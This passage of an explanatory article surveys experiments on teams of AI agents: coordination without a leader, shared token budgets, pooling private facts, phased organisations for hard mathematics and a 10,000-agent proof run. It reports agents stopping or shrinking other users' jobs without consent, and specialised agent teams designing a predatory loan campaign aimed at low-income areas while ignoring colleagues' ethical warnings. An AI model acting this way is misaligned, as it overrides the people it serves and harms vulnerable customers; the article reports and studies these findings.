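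In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as the team.

The lack of an executive shows most clearly in the token budget. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. The team had to drop about two-thirds of the work, but each agent at first knew only what its own user wanted. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

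Some agents took charge without permission. GPT-5.6 and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Teams usually scored higher in episodes where this happened, perhaps because the intruders supplied priorities that nobody else had set. But the users who lost their jobs had never given those agents the right to decide. (Another model judged whether there had been consent, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check its judgements against human ones.)

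The coordinator also had an advantage unrelated to authority, because it saw everything. To measure this, the clinic experiment had patients give all the urgent facts in one call or spread them over two to five calls. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the team trailed the coordinator by 36 points when the facts were scattered but by only 4 when they came together. With Opus 5, the gap was 14 points when the facts were scattered and 12 when they came together, so missing facts explain little of it. The Opus agents often had the information but booked the patient for a later day rather than move a routine appointment.

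Letting agents send messages did not always help. In the clinic, where agents shared a calendar and patient notes, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without messages and 70% with them. In the token-budget environment, which had no shared notes, Opus 5 teams without messages reached only 7% of the best possible value.

### Where a leader helped

Paliskara and colleagues added a leader to the Claude teams that shared a token budget. The leader had no jobs of its own. In some runs only the leader could start or stop jobs, and in others it could only advise. Teams with either kind of leader did better than leaderless teams at every size, so an executive helped here even without the power to enforce its decisions. When the leader was also told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but the largest teams did not.

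In the release queue, the team with a leader reached 97% of the best possible value with both models, more than the coordinator did. But the researchers had also told every agent the release manager's order of priority. Without a leader, Opus 5 agents that knew this order did about as well, and so did Sonnet 5 agents that also knew to drop the last change on the list. The team had lacked this order. Until the agents knew it, they merged changes in order of value for at most 49% of pairs, compared with at least 97% for the coordinator. A leader can supply such an order, but if a person has already decided it, a sentence in every agent's brief can too. These runs covered only three scenarios, and the team with a leader attempted each one five times.

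In the group orders, having a leader made no difference when Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes. With Opus 5, the team honoured the special request in 47% of reruns when only the leader could place the order, and in 46% when nothing was changed. The problem was that the order often went in too early. Another agent had nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but the message reached that agent's context in time in only 47% to 67% of cases. A leader can also order too early, so appointing one does not fix this. When the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, the team honoured the request in 73% of reruns.

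At the clinic, better instructions alone raised the teams' success rates above the coordinator's. The strongest set told agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives, and finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for the Opus 5 team and from 65.3% to 91.8% for the Sonnet 5 team. However, the coordinator did not receive these instructions and might have improved with them too.

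An appointed leader was therefore most useful where nobody had set priorities. Where the team only needed a rule or had to wait for a message, a change to the brief or the harness could fix the problem more simply. But all these remedies require someone who controls the whole system. Paliskara and colleagues point out that when strangers' agents meet in a shared workspace, there may be nobody who can appoint a leader or write the rules.

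### Facts that only one agent has

A team of equals can also do a bad job of integrating what its members know. Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three strengths of candidate A, and each also knows one strength of candidate B that the others don't. Together they know four strengths of B and three of A, so they should choose B. But each agent starts out knowing three strengths of A and only one of B. If they mainly discuss what they all know, they will choose A.

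Anthropic ran 400 episodes of this kind per model, with groups of four agents making decisions on matters such as hiring, investment or buying property. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. An executive that asked each agent for everything it knew could avoid many of these errors, provided the reports included the decisive fact.

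Teams can also waste their best member's knowledge. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, a study from Emory and Stanford universities, compared each self-organising team with its strongest member. According to Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026), teams fell short of that member even when they knew who the expert was. They tended to settle somewhere between the expert's opinion and everyone else's, and larger teams did worse.

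Simple averaging would produce this pattern. If the expert correctly estimates 100 and three others say 60, the average is 70. With nine others saying 60, it is 64. An executive could use the expert's answer alone, but it would first have to identify the expert, which is difficult when nobody tells it who that is.

Dividing a goal among agents may also leave none of them responsible for part of it. Infobae describes 12 simulated tasks in which teams of agents with specialised roles achieved better business results than single agents but behaved less ethically. In one, a bank wanted higher margins on new loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory lending. It scored 0.1 out of 1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team designed a campaign aimed at people in low-income areas and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. Agents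 with narrow roles concentrated on their own parts, and some ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns. The gap between teams and single agents was much smaller with a newer model, Opus 4.5, so it depends on the model as well as on the division of roles.

Agent teams can also have trouble stopping. In Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, the podcaster Evan Ratliff recounts that his team of agents "talked themselves to death". He then limited each agent's turns in a meeting, and the agents often spent those turns on compliments.

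### A phased team on 23 hard problems

Agents that talk constantly may all settle on the same mistaken idea, but if they never talk, they can't build on each other's discoveries. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, tried to combine the benefits of working apart and working together. They applied ideas from research on human organisations, such as groupthink, to research-level mathematics.

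The researchers describe how a simple system settles into one line of reasoning, which they call an idea basin, and stays there. Their own system explores alternative lines of reasoning in one phase, then has a team check each promising answer in another. The researchers designed this organisation, so the agents did not have to discover it.

| GPT-6.1 Sol on the 23 hardest ArXivMath problems | Solved | Equivalent number of problems |
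|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 35% | 8 |
| Team of four | 57% | 13 |
| Phased organisation | 78% | 18 |

These percentages measure the effect of organisation only if all three systems used the same number of tokens, and solve rates alone can't show whether they did. Following more lines of reasoning and giving each promising answer to a team both use extra tokens. Much of the advantage of Anthropic's research system over a single agent probably came from using more tokens, and the same could be true here.

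Even with equal budgets, 23 problems are enough for only a rough ranking. Suppose each system attempted each problem once, and the phased organisation solved everything the independent agents did plus ten more. If the two were equally good, a split that uneven would occur about once in 500 times. If instead the phased organisation solved twelve problems that the independent agents missed, and missed two that they solved, a split that uneven would occur about once in 77 times. The phased organisation was therefore very probably better than the independent agents on this set.

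The phased organisation's lead over the team of four is less certain. Even if it solved all 13 problems that the team solved and five more, two equally good systems would produce a split that uneven one time in 16. The phased organisation's true success rate on similar problems could be anywhere from about 58% to 90%. These were the hardest problems in the collection, so the gains may not carry over to easier ones, where a single agent has less room to improve.

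Lattimer and colleagues also tested whether the best structure depends on the task. The same ten agents could work as one group or as separate teams, and choosing the better structure raised scores on the ProgramLab benchmark by up to 13 points. This fits contingency theory, the view in research on human organisations that no structure is best for every job. Kim and colleagues' opposite results for finance and Minecraft had already suggested the same. A person or program therefore has to choose a structure before the work begins, even if the best choice is a team without a leader.

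### The case for letting agents organise themselves

The designer of an organisation of agents need not be a person. Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, writes in his newsletter One Useful Thing that he used to expect people to design organisations for agents as carefully as they build companies, but had changed his mind by the autumn of 2026. He now applies to management the "bitter lesson" of artificial intelligence, that general learning methods with more computing power keep overtaking rules people write by hand.

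Mollick argues that much of management exists because of human limitations. People have their own goals, keep information to themselves and need a lot of effort to communicate. He thinks agents have far fewer of these problems and so need less structure to coordinate them. As an example, he asked OpenAI's Codex for ideas for his next post, and it started three agents. When he described three teams in a few sentences, it started thirteen agents.

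Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, came to a similar view from the technical side. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, he had long thought that the field relied on methods that needed too much handholding and wouldn't scale. Earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to reach objectives together. If Brown is right, some of the failures in the 2026 experiments stem from too little training with other agents and will become less common as models get more of it.

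Some evidence supports such a trend. Mythos 5 agents nearly always reached a truce over the conflicting orders, and their groups were much better than others at pooling private facts. Sonnet 5 agents could work on shared files without blocking each other. But the same experiments contradict part of Mollick's argument, his claim that agents don't protect their turf. Anthropic's agents protected theirs vigorously once they had incompatible orders. They also failed to use information that other members held. When each agent served a different user, teams of recent models such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still did worse than a single agent.

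Codex was the executive in Mollick's example, because it decided how many agents to start and what each would do, so the example also doesn't show that a team can do without one. Kimi K2.5, too, has one model at the top. Mollick's argument is stronger as a claim about who designs the organisation. A model may well learn to divide work better than a person can prescribe, and may also learn when to put one agent in charge.

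Training may not remove one limit on agent teams. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, teams offer large gains only on tasks that divide into parts that need little shared context. Epoch AI believes most economically important tasks qualify, though it calls the exact share an open problem. Yan's objection to agents that write in parallel also rests on the need for shared context.

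### Ten thousand agents on one theorem

The most impressive case for self-organisation is a mathematics run that OpenAI announced on September 8, 2026. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions in three dimensions. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution.

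One Useful Thing describes an organisation with very little structure. OpenAI gave groups of agents different problems, then moved the effort to Navier–Stokes as they made progress. Codex passed the best ideas from group to group. Within a group, the agents exchanged ideas on their own. They sent about 2.7 million messages, or 270 per agent, with each agent sending roughly three an hour.

The run still had some executive control. People at OpenAI set the goals, divided the agents into groups and decided on the change of direction, and Codex did part of the integration. One layer down, the agents decided who would pursue which idea and which messages mattered. This was a large share of the work, and no person could have read the messages fast enough to do it.

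Mathematics also made the goal check easier. According to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, writing the proof in Lean took another 17 hours, but mathematicians now don't have to trust the agents or read their messages. They still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem, as with Lu and colleagues' physics theorem. When Mollick wrote, nobody had formally accepted the proof, although he thought the Clay Institute regarded the matter as settled.

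The swarm's contribution is uncertain. Brown attributed less than 10% of the success to the multi-agent approach and the rest to the strength of the unreleased model. He also said he had no evidence that the job needed 10,000 agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well.

Economists use a parameter, λ, to describe how well work can be done in parallel. If N agents work at once, their combined speed is N^λ times the speed of one. When λ is 1, N agents work N times as fast as one, and the lower λ is, the more they get in each other's way. Understanding AI reports that Toby Ord of Oxford University estimates λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is similar to estimates for human teams.

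| Agents | Speed with λ = 0.5 | Speed with λ = 0.7 | Speed with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 126 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 631 | 10,000 |

If the mathematics run followed the same curve, 1,000 agents would have needed 3.2 to 5 times as long, or about 12 to 18 days instead of less than four. They would have used between a third and a half as much computing time. But OpenAI ran a different model on a different task, so the run's λ may lie outside Ord's range.

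Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5 also suggest that large swarms mainly save time. Going from one agent to ten brought the biggest improvement. After two hours, a team of 100 was far ahead of teams of 10 and 30, but the smaller teams caught up when given more time. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, reported a contrary result in September. On some benchmarks, their agent teams scored higher than single agents that had ample time and resources, and on one task only the team reached the end. The teams helped most on long tasks where the agents could check their progress.

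To find out what self-organisation contributed to the proof, OpenAI would have to run the same model on the same problem with the same total budget, once under a designed hierarchy and once as a single agent. Brown said the company had not even tried it with 1,000 agents, because such runs are expensive.
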